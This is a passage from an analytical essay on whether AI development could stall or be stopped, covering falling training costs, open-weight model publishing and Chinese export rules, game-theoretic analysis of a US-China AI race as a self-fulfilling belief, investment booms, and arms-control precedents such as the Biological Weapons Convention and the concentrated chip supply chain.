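Better training methods might matter more than any of these uses. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that continued, a model that costs $4 billion to train today would cost about $670 million after one year, $110 million after two and $19 million after three. A rich university could then train from scratch a model that only a handful of companies can train now, and perhaps improve on it.

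If funding collapsed, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance would probably fall more slowly. Better methods come from experiments, and those would be cut too. Epoch AI finds that laboratories use more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, even at smaller companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu. Some methods also save more computation at larger scales, so small runs would not show their full value. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, written in 2025, describes growth in computing power as the key to AI progress, with algorithms and data as other crucial factors.

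AI models could do some of the missing research, since the best open ones can write code and run experiments. In April, Epoch thought the speed-up AI developers got from using AI this way was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". The models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement may be out of date. But automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments, and the economist Phil Trammell argued in an Epoch report in July that the difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results could limit even millions of them.

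The price of using AI would also keep falling, though probably more slowly than it has. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year. Some prices have fallen much faster than average. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later, a 750-fold fall.

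The cheap answers came from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that did not exist when the expensive answers were produced. If developers trained no new models, prices could fall only through better chips, better software and more competition. In the thought experiment they could still train small models, so today's best performance would probably get much cheaper for some years without anyone surpassing it. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* uses "catch-up" for this fall in the cost of scores that some model has already reached.

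### Why companies publish their models

All of this assumes a good stock of published models, which exists only because companies with money chose to publish them. In a paper for the same American commission, Luong found that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge much less than their foreign competitors for high-end products. Low prices and free weights attract users, who adapt the models and report problems, and the improved models attract more users. A company can benefit even if it earns little from the model itself, but Chinese laboratories have struggled to turn popularity into enough money for the next model.

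Stanford HAI traces the habit to late 2022, when Washington restricted chip sales to China and ChatGPT appeared a month later. Chinese developers hurried to catch up, and many began by building on the open models of Meta, an American company. The Chinese state has its own reasons to approve. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that China cannot match American hardware, so it lets developers around the world improve its software, which partly offsets the chip controls. Open models may also help Chinese chip makers reduce programmers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software.

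These reasons could disappear, and some companies have already changed their minds. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but in April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model as a closed service. Alibaba has been keeping more of its best models closed. After DeepSeek's success, however, Baidu published a model it had meant to keep closed. American companies still publish some models. The investor Tunguz (2026) lists Inkling, which the start-up Thinking Machines released in July under a permissive licence, among that summer's large open models. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing, the stock of public models would grow much more slowly, even if every laboratory were fully funded.

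### Beijing's export rules

In 2026 the Chinese government began to take more control over the publication of AI models. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that companies had warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and make them lose users abroad. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping reaffirmed his support for open source but also called for new laws and systems to monitor risk, which Trivium China (2026) thought could mean stronger controls on publishing weights.

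AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes China's formal proposal of 16 October to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not to foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Companies had to start registering some transfers immediately, before the rules were final.

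Six days later a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. It said companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's models were already available worldwide, so the registration mainly showed that the government wants oversight when the technology itself goes abroad.

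The proposal does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Even the Chinese government, which has unusual power over its companies, does not propose to take back published weights, which supports the premise that nobody can. But the proposal would give that government a say over each future release, with stricter rules for weights than for online services, which a company can switch off.

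In Washington, Kimi K3's release in July reopened an argument about restricting open-weight models, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Trivium China reports that Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Sanctions could make American companies wary of using Chinese models, but they could not delete the copies those companies already have. Published weights would be difficult to cover in any treaty for the same reason.

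Published weights are therefore a strong reason to think that the world will keep using the AI it has, but a weak reason to think that AI will keep improving. A lasting halt to frontier training could easily meet Grunewald's test for an AI winter, which counts only investment, even while the number of people using AI went on rising. This could hardly have happened in Britain after 1973, when few people outside the laboratories used AI at all.

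## Inevitability as a self-fulfilling belief

Rivalry, many funders, government money and published weights each make a retreat from AI less likely or less complete, but none of them rules one out. Many people still say that nobody can stop AI, and this belief could help make AI harder to stop. A government may speed up because it expects its rival to, and voters may give up on regulation because they think it is pointless.

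### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Some people who call advanced AI inevitable mean that nothing in physics or mathematics prevents a machine from doing most mental work, so researchers who keep trying will find a way to build one. Others mean that companies and governments will build such machines because each of them, given what it now wants and fears, does better by going ahead. Still others say it to persuade, because people who think something is bound to happen are more willing to invest in it and less inclined to regulate it.

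The technical claim can be true while the claim about incentives is false. Engineers know how to build a supersonic airliner, yet no airline has flown one since Concorde retired in 2003. Incentives also change much faster than technical possibilities, since a new law, a market crash or an accident can alter them within months. Amodei makes both claims in his essay, and a reader can accept his technical remark about the transistor but reject his argument that other companies would replace any that held back.

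The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI, because people assume that if one company doesn't build AGI another will. It said this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate a solution to climate change and AGI is therefore the best hope. But somebody with a motive to call AI inevitable may still be right, so exposing the motive does not refute the technical claim or the claim about incentives.

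### A sound bank and a false rumour

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the idea its name and its best-known example. In his invented story, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but some depositors hear that it cannot pay its debts and queue to take out their savings. The queue frightens other depositors into joining it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so the bank soon fails. The rumour was false at first but came true because people acted on it.

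Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the view true. He contrasted it with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail. For instance, a forecast of heavy traffic may send so many drivers another way that the road stays clear.

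One of Merton's shorter examples resembles the argument about AI. The leaders of two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps bring it about.

After the event, a self-fulfilling belief looks like a correct forecast because what it predicted has happened. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) tests for one by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something different. A rumour that the Last National Bank was sound would have saved it, but no rumour could have saved a bank that had already lost its depositors' money. Biggs also changes Merton's word "false" to "false or arbitrary", because sometimes there is no settled fact for the belief to contradict. When police charge an unruly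 crowd and the crowd fights back, it may make little sense to ask whether the crowd was violent before the charge. Whether China will race to build AGI may be unsettled in the same way.

Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. British drivers keep to the left because other British drivers do, but they know this, so he calls it a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy. The depositors in a bank run think they have discovered that the bank is insolvent, when they are making it so. Two governments that knew they were racing only because of each other would be more like the drivers, and could at least discuss changing the convention. If both thought the race came from the nature of the technology, they would have no reason to look for a way to end it.

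### When a belief about the rival matters

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who want their country to race to AGI may be relying on a self-fulfilling belief. They argue that no government is certain to race, and that a government that races because it expects its rival to do so may cause the rival to start. Whether they are right depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, which they set out in four payoff tables.

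Each table shows a game between two players, who can race or hold back. The first table represents the view they oppose. Both players get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both do better if neither races than if both do.

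Let p be the chance that the rival races. On average, racing is then worth 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p, and holding back is worth 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p. Racing is better by 1 + p, which is positive for any p, so a government should race whatever it believes about its rival. If these are the true payoffs, people who say a race is inevitable are right, and their belief about the rival does not help cause it.

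The second table lowers each player's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because haste makes disasters such as losing control of AI more likely. Racing still has the higher expected payoff, now by 1 at every value of p. The extra danger makes the race worse for both players without giving either a reason to stop alone.

In the third table, racing alone is worth 3 instead of 4, because whoever builds AGI first may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy", meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. This is correct only in the strictest sense. If the rival races with probability p, racing is worth 3 − 2p and holding back 3 − 3p, so racing is better unless the rival is certain to hold back, in which case the two are equal. A government that saw a 1% chance of the rival racing should still race. The third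 table therefore supports restraint much less than they suggest.

Their case depends on the fourth table, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperating would reduce the dangers of AI and might also lower the risk of war. If p is the probability that the other side races, racing is worth 3 − 2p and holding back is worth 5 − 5p, so holding back is better when p is below 2/3. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player prefers to do what it expects the other to do. Two governments that each think the other is 80% likely to race will both race, and each will conclude that it judged the other correctly. If each put the chance at 50%, both would hold back.

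For this to happen, mutual restraint only has to be worth more than racing alone; it need not be worth as much as 5. With payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, the better choice changes at p = 1/2.

| Mutual restraint | Racing alone | Mutual racing | Holding back alone | Racing is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Always (their first table) |
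| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Always (their second) |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If p is above 0 (their third) |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If p is above 2/3 (their fourth) |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | If p is above 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Never |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | If p is below 1/2 |

In the last two rows, a disaster such as human extinction is worse than a rival's victory, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside. Mutual racing is then worse than holding back alone. In the sixth row, a government should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race. In the last row, racing alone is still tempting, and a government should race only if it thinks its rival probably won't. A general belief that everybody will race would then defeat itself by frightening both sides into holding back.

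In an assurance game, let a be the amount by which mutual restraint beats racing alone, and b the amount by which mutual racing beats holding back alone. If both are positive, holding back is better as long as p, the probability that the rival races, is below a/(a + b). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on their particular numbers, and the warning also applies to thresholds such as 2/3. Whether a threshold exists depends only on how the players rank the four outcomes.

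### Where the payoffs come from

Governments have to estimate these payoffs. The 4 for racing alone and the 0 for holding back alone both come from the belief that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt this. An AI might dominate a rival fifteen steps behind but not one a single step behind. A rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model. On a scale of five security levels, where the fifth would stop a determined and well-funded state, AI companies are generally thought to have reached only the second or third.

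One objection is that an intelligence explosion could give one country a large lead before its rivals had time to steal or sabotage anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast development would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the AI, including the country that built it. The objection still has some force, because a government might think it could keep control.

Their doubts lead them to lower the value of racing alone, but they leave the value of holding back alone at 0, even though they write elsewhere in the paper that losing the race would be much less terrible without a decisive advantage, because the loser could catch up. Raising the second value as well would have strengthened their case. If holding back alone were worth 1 in the third table, racing and holding back would be equally good at every value of p. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0,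 raising the 0 to 0.5 would move the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3.

The race can be an assurance game even if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. A country that raced alone could also lose control of the AI. Suppose the probability of this is q, and that it would be as bad as domination by a rival, which is worth 0. Racing alone in the first table is then worth 4(1 − q), which is less than the 3 for mutual restraint if q is above 25%.

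At a q of 10%, racing alone is worth 3.6 and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. At 40%, racing alone is worth 2.4 and mutual racing 1.2, so holding back is better if p is below 1/3. The type of game therefore depends on q, which nobody knows. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

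A government's choice therefore depends partly on what it expects its rival to do and partly on what it thinks the contest is worth. The race narrative can affect both, by leading a government to believe that its rival is racing and that the winner will dominate the world. A government that believes the second claim may regard an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about the rival will then not stop it from racing. Believing that the rival will race can make it true, but whether AI brings a decisive advantage depends mostly on facts that belief doesn't change.

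The fact that people are racing also does not show that racing is in their interest. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. She compares her position to standing in front of chess champions who are playing hard and saying that this is not a chess tournament. She accepts that people may fairly find this odd, but the champions' effort shows only that they think there is a prize. Similarly, when executives asked in September 2026 for everyone to slow down together, their request did not show which game they were in. Players in a prisoner's dilemma and players in an assurance game would both ask for that, and would act differently only once the others had slowed down.

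### Rivals

According to *Against racing to AGI*, racing may convince a rival that it must race to avoid domination, or lead it to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is not feasible. Either belief can change the rival's behaviour. The paper claims with more confidence that racing would change how a rival sees its incentives than that the paper's own tables describe the real ones. This is sensible, since a government acts on the payoffs it perceives.

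The rival does not have to be very suspicious. Biggs points out that people often act on doubtful beliefs when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A depositor who withdraws savings from a sound bank loses almost nothing, while one who leaves them in a failing bank may lose everything. In the formula for the threshold, this corresponds to a large b. If a is 1 and b is 9, a government should race whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival will, so it may race even if it thinks the rival will probably hold back.

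The missile gap is the usual historical example. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compares current attitudes to AI with the late 1950s, when American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. By 1961 satellite photographs showed only a handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the Americans had. The United States went on to build about a thousand, and the Soviet Union had caught up by around 1970. American fear of a Soviet build-up may well have helped cause one. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to want missiles, including its humiliation over Cuba in 1962, so it might have built them anyway.

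In their paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that both the race narrative and an actual race might encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict. An essay from the AI Now Institute also cites the paper on the danger of deepening suspicion between rivals, and even of cyberattacks or attacks on AI researchers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that the narrative reflected real changes, such as companies' competition for a small pool of talented researchers and China's announcement of ambitious goals.

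More recently, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge announced a collection of essays against treating AI as a race, with contributors including the historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they argued that the race comparison gets its power less from its accuracy than from its ability to become self-fulfilling. This is plausible if the two governments are in an assurance game, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison is accurate.

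American fears have already had one effect that resembles Merton's example of the two nations. Washington restricted chip sales to keep China from getting ahead, which gave Beijing a strong reason to fund its own chip industry, and that spending can now look like evidence of a race. But Biggs insists that a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if the situation actually changes to match it, and that if believers merely think it has, that is confirmation bias. China's government does not yet appear to be racing, so the prophecy has not come true, although Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if belief in a race spreads.

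Merton doubted that telling people the truth would be enough to stop such a process. His main example was the belief among white American trade unionists that black workers were natural strikebreakers. Unions refused to admit black workers, and thousands of them, short of other jobs, took work from employers whose staff were on strike. In industries where unions later admitted them, black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. By analogy, what Beijing visibly does or refrains from doing will probably calm Washington more than articles explaining that China is not racing, and the same applies in reverse.

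### Investors

Companies keep saying that AGI is close, and the AI Now Institute argues that this protects their market by keeping money flowing into the chips and data centres they need. It also notes that they use the term loosely. An agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. This is good evidence that companies use predictions of AGI to sell themselves, but weaker evidence that investors would otherwise have left, since AI Now does not compare investors who believed the predictions with those who didn't.

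Biggs describes how belief can keep an investment boom going. Some people buy because they expect high returns. Later buyers' money pushes up the price or pays the early buyers directly, and the early buyers' profits attract more people. The purest case is the scheme Charles Ponzi ran in Boston in 1920. He promised 50% in 45 days from trading international postal coupons, a trade he never attempted. In January seventeen people had invested about a hundred dollars each. The money coming in then quadrupled every month, and about twenty thousand people invested in July. Until the scheme collapsed, the belief that it paid 50% was true, because people who believed it kept investing and their money paid the earlier investors.

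AI investment is different, because the money buys chips and pays researchers, and models have improved as a result. People who invest because they expect models to improve help to improve them, which brings in customers and seems to justify the investment. This is probably the strongest case of a self-fulfilling belief in AI. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and hardly anybody would spend that without expecting it to work.

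Money can make a belief in inevitability come true only if there is a technical route to what investors expect. AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose planners funded years of work because they were confident in existing AI methods, but the work did not make those methods good enough.

Investors also do not need to believe in AGI to keep buying. Anthropic's share offering succeeded in November 2026 even though fund managers' worries about overinvestment in AI were at a record high. Some buyers may have thought Anthropic was an exception, and others may have expected to sell to more enthusiastic buyers. Biggs's definition excludes a bubble made up only of the second group, because nobody in it misunderstands what is happening. Such investors' money would still pay for data centres, but they would be quicker to sell than investors who believe in AGI.

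### A resigned public

A belief that AI is unstoppable could also fulfil itself by discouraging the people who might stop AI. Voters who think regulation is hopeless don't demand it, legislators who hear no demand don't act, and the lack of rules looks like proof that nobody could have made any. These voters, unlike governments in a prisoner's dilemma, may have nothing to gain from the race.

Some experimental evidence supports the first step. Shortly before the 2000 presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed Americans and gave different groups different impressions of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win. People with strong party loyalty found a candidate's victory more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if they supported his opponent. Other respondents did not show this pattern. Kay, Jimenez and Jost concluded that people start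 to make the best of an important event before it happens, even if they did not want it.

The experiment suggests that people who constantly hear that AI is inevitable might start to mind it less. But a presidential election has a fixed date, one of two men will certainly win, and a single voter can hardly affect the result. AI policy has no such deadline, and people can dispute whether its outcome is certain. People can also dislike AI and feel powerless about it, so a poll that asks only whether they like it does not measure resignation. To detect the effect, researchers would have to ask the same people over time how likely they think advanced AI is and how much they want it, and see whether the two answers change together.

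In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist and 5 as critical, while the other 3 presented several views. Enthusiasts and catastrophists alike tended to treat time as moving in one direction that nobody can change, and to write as if AI developed by itself. In such accounts, citizens can only adapt or react, although the people who build AI are making choices all along. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues conclude that this language leaves less room for democratic decisions.

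The study is useful evidence about the language, but it did not test how that language affects readers. Its sample also shows that talk of rapid, frightening progress does not always encourage people to give up. In one of the catastrophist texts, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that everyone will die if development continues, in order to persuade people to stop. If they did, his prediction would be a suicidal prophecy in Merton's sense.

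AI Now is more suspicious of such warnings. It thinks they make AI seem all-powerful, feed the idea of an arms race with China and so help the companies being criticised. This has probably happened in Washington, where fear of what China could do with advanced AI helped to justify the chip controls. But readers who learn that AI is dangerous may conclude either that their own country must build it first or that nobody should build it, depending largely on whether they think other countries can stop.

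### The reply that belief follows progress

Many people who call AI inevitable would reply that they are only reporting what they see. Models keep improving, prices keep falling, and more people keep using them. On this view, the progress causes the belief in inevitability and not the reverse, just as an astronomer's belief about a comet has no effect on its path.

Biggs reviewed the evidence and found that self-fulfilling prophecies are less common than sociologists had supposed, which should make critics cautious. In experiments, teachers' expectations do affect pupils' test results, typically by a modest amount. Outside experiments, though, their expectations are usually accurate and mostly reflect how well the pupils have already done. A critic must therefore show both that a belief could make itself true and that it was inaccurate to begin with.

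The history of AI gives the reply some support. Neural networks, the technology behind today's models, were out of fashion for long periods, and the few researchers who kept working on them got little encouragement from funders. Their methods eventually worked, and widespread belief came afterwards. Critics who thought that recent talk of progress was mostly hype have also lost ground. AI Now cited a survey published in March 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argued in the same year that models still struggled with problems very different from those in their training data. By 2026 models were doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies, which was much better than most of the sceptics had expected.

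Evidence that belief followed progress in the past does not show that future progress would happen without belief. Neural network research survived on small grants for decades because experiments were cheap. Frontier models require investors to commit billions of dollars before they can know the result, so next year's AI capabilities depend partly on how many people are confident enough to pay for them.

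An experiment by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, which Biggs describes, shows how the two causes can work together. Visitors to a website could listen to songs and see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. Partway through, the researchers secretly reversed the rankings, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Downloads of the supposedly popular songs rose and downloads of the others fell, but over time the very best songs climbed back up. False information strongly affected what people chose, but quality still mattered. By analogy, a wave of pessimism could sharply cut AI spending for some years even if the technology deserved the money, and a good technology would probably recover.

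### How confidence can cause a bust

Investors who expect high returns in a boom driven by belief are proved right for a while, like the depositors in Merton's example who expect their bank to fail, but they are eventually proved wrong because the money coming in stops growing. Biggs notes that the final collapse refutes the belief that started the boom. The belief that "AI investment can only go up" is therefore partly self-fulfilling and, in the longer run, possibly self-defeating.

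Certainty makes a collapse more likely because it encourages people to borrow. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million. If it borrows half the money, it can repay its lenders as long as the data centre is still worth $50 million. If it is certain of demand, it may borrow $90 million instead. A fall in value of just over 10%, which it could have survived with the smaller loan, would then leave it owing more than the data centre is worth. If many companies and lenders are equally confident, a single piece of bad news can ruin a lot of them together.

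People who say an AI winter is impossible may therefore make one slightly more likely, if investors take them seriously. The effect is probably small, because most of the spending comes from large companies with other businesses, and their managers can expect the next data centre to be profitable without believing that a winter is impossible. The danger is greater for companies that have borrowed heavily and have only one or two customers.

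Once the mood changes, a lender may refuse to renew a loan to a healthy AI company because it expects other lenders to refuse, and the company could then fail for lack of cash, like the bank in Merton's story. Biggs finds that such failures have been rarer than the story suggests. Studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his story, found that the banks that failed were already weaker than those that survived. Large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, kept their confidence in the sound ones. Deposit insurance, which some American states provided in the 1920s, halved the number of banks that had to suspend withdrawals because of a run, but runs had caused only a small share of all suspensions.

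If the same pattern held in AI, a panic would mostly close companies that were already in trouble. Cloud companies with large profits from advertising and shopping would resemble the sound banks. A laboratory that cannot cover its costs is harder to classify, because its soundness depends on revenue several years away. Even its largest investors are guessing about that revenue, so they may not be able to calm everyone else as the big depositors did.

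A widespread fear of a winter could also help prevent one, if it came early enough for companies to borrow less and build more slowly. The fund managers who said in November that companies were overinvesting could have that effect if the companies listened. But if the fund managers all tried to sell before one another, they would help cause the fall they feared.

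## Whether rivals could agree to stop

Rivals have agreed to stop before, even on weapons that both had spent decades developing. People who say that nobody can stop AI usually mean that the United States and China will never make such an agreement about it. These agreements tend to last if the parties fear the same danger, are few enough to bargain, can check what the others are doing, and would lose by cheating. Biological weapons are the most useful precedent, because the superpowers agreed to ban them and one then cheated on an enormous scale.

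### The ban on biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would give them up and keep only defensive research. No treaty required this, and he asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

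Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use, because they acted slowly, depended on the weather, and might infect the side that used them. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that even if biological weapons worked, the United States would be safer if nobody developed them, because a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people helps weak countries more than it helps a superpower.

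The Soviet government had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate one on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

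Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and hid much of a new weapons programme inside it. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Western experts disagreed for more than a decade about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

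Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had a hidden programme too. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in 1991 and found them disused. Without inspectors, the Soviet Union could cheat, and the United States could not prove that it was complying. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories.

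The American half of this story is encouraging. The United States stopped alone, as it also did with its supersonic airliner, and came to no harm even though its rival carried on. But Nixon gave up something that his advisers thought nearly worthless, and hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing thinks that about AI. The Soviet half shows that a treaty does little when nobody can check it and nobody is punished for breaking it. Cheating on an AI treaty would be harder to hide in one respect, because a large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, whereas a germ-weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory.

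### What each government fears

Concern about AI is now widespread among governments. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised it during the UN General Assembly's main week in September, compared with three in 2017. A halt would need a more specific shared concern, because governments worried about different dangers will want different restrictions.

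In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China pledged to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that serious defence officials in both capitals had once suspected the other side of putting AI in or near its nuclear command systems. Experts outside government had kept a halting dialogue going through administrations of both American parties. The presidents made the pledge when relations were bad, which is a reason to try for other agreements. But it was easy to make, because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to give up anything it valued.

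Patricia Kim, in the same collection, thinks the two countries also share a fear of terrorists and rogue states, which could use AI without the caution that great powers have learned. This shared fear is plausible and could support joint rules on who may obtain dangerous models. But if the two governments fear only third parties, they will not restrict their own laboratories.

The fear that could justify a halt is that the winner of a race would lose control of what it had built, which would threaten the leader as much as the follower. The November essay in the Chinese journal Qiushi expressed this fear, and so have several American executives. Trump's view is less clear. When he met Xi in Shenzhen in November, he objected that rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted people to stay in control of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*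 (2026) reported. American documents now use the term "super intelligence", but this may not refer to machines beyond human ability. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses the new phrase for AI in general.

The American industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts the executives who asked for a slower pace in September with the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who want to press ahead. That month Trump gathered a number of executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

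### How many parties would have to agree

Two governments negotiated most nuclear arms control. Frontier AI involves at least a dozen companies, and every extra party makes an agreement more fragile. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others. Two parties will both comply about 90% of the time, but thirteen will all comply only about 51% of the time. Each of the thirteen knows this and so has a reason to prepare for another party to cheat.

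Companies could not easily make an agreement to stop by themselves. Competitors who jointly promise to hold back a product risk breaking American antitrust law, so they would want the government's permission first. Governments could also reduce the number of parties to about two if each passed a law binding its own laboratories. China already licenses chatbots and has proposed controls on exporting models. The United States has used its power over companies mainly to restrict what they sell to China, and a halt would require it to police the firms it regards as national champions.

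Other countries matter less for now. France and Canada have capable AI companies, and any state with enough money could invite a laboratory that wanted to leave America. But it would also have to supply the laboratory with chips, which are much easier to control than researchers.

Published weights would also weaken a ban on training new frontier models, because anyone who broke it could start from the open models already released instead of from nothing. DeepSeek spent only about $294,000 on the extra training that produced R1. Inspectors looking for multibillion-dollar projects would not notice one that small. If many people kept making such improvements, the technology could advance some way past the point where governments thought they had stopped it.

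A halt would therefore probably have to restrict the publication of new weights too, and this would hurt China more, because its laboratories depend on free models to win customers abroad. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the treatment of open-source models and chip export controls among the issues the two governments need to settle early. It also describes how talks in Geneva started badly in May 2024, when the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

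### The few companies that make the chips

Laboratories have multiplied, but the machines they depend on still come from a handful of firms. The shares below are industry estimates for 2025.

| Stage | Main firms | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest chip patterns | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
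| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 60% |
| | Micron (United States) and Samsung (South Korea) | 20% each |
| Design of AI chips, by revenue | Nvidia (United States) | 80% or more |

A new competitor can hire researchers and download a model, but it cannot build a leading data centre without buying from most of the few firms that supply advanced chips and the equipment to make them. If ASML, TSMC and the three main memory makers reported what they sold and to whom, governments could account for most of the world's new capacity to train frontier models. Nuclear agreements depend on a similar bottleneck, because only a few kinds of facility can make the material for a bomb. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention had no such bottleneck to rely on, because bacteria are easy to grow.

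Every firm in the table is in the United States or a country that depends on it for security. This makes a halt easier for Washington to enforce and harder for Beijing to accept, because Washington could cut off China's supply at any time and Beijing could not do the same in return. China has different leverage, since it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many other products. Neither government wants the other to cut off its supplies, so the two threats could help hold both to an agreement.

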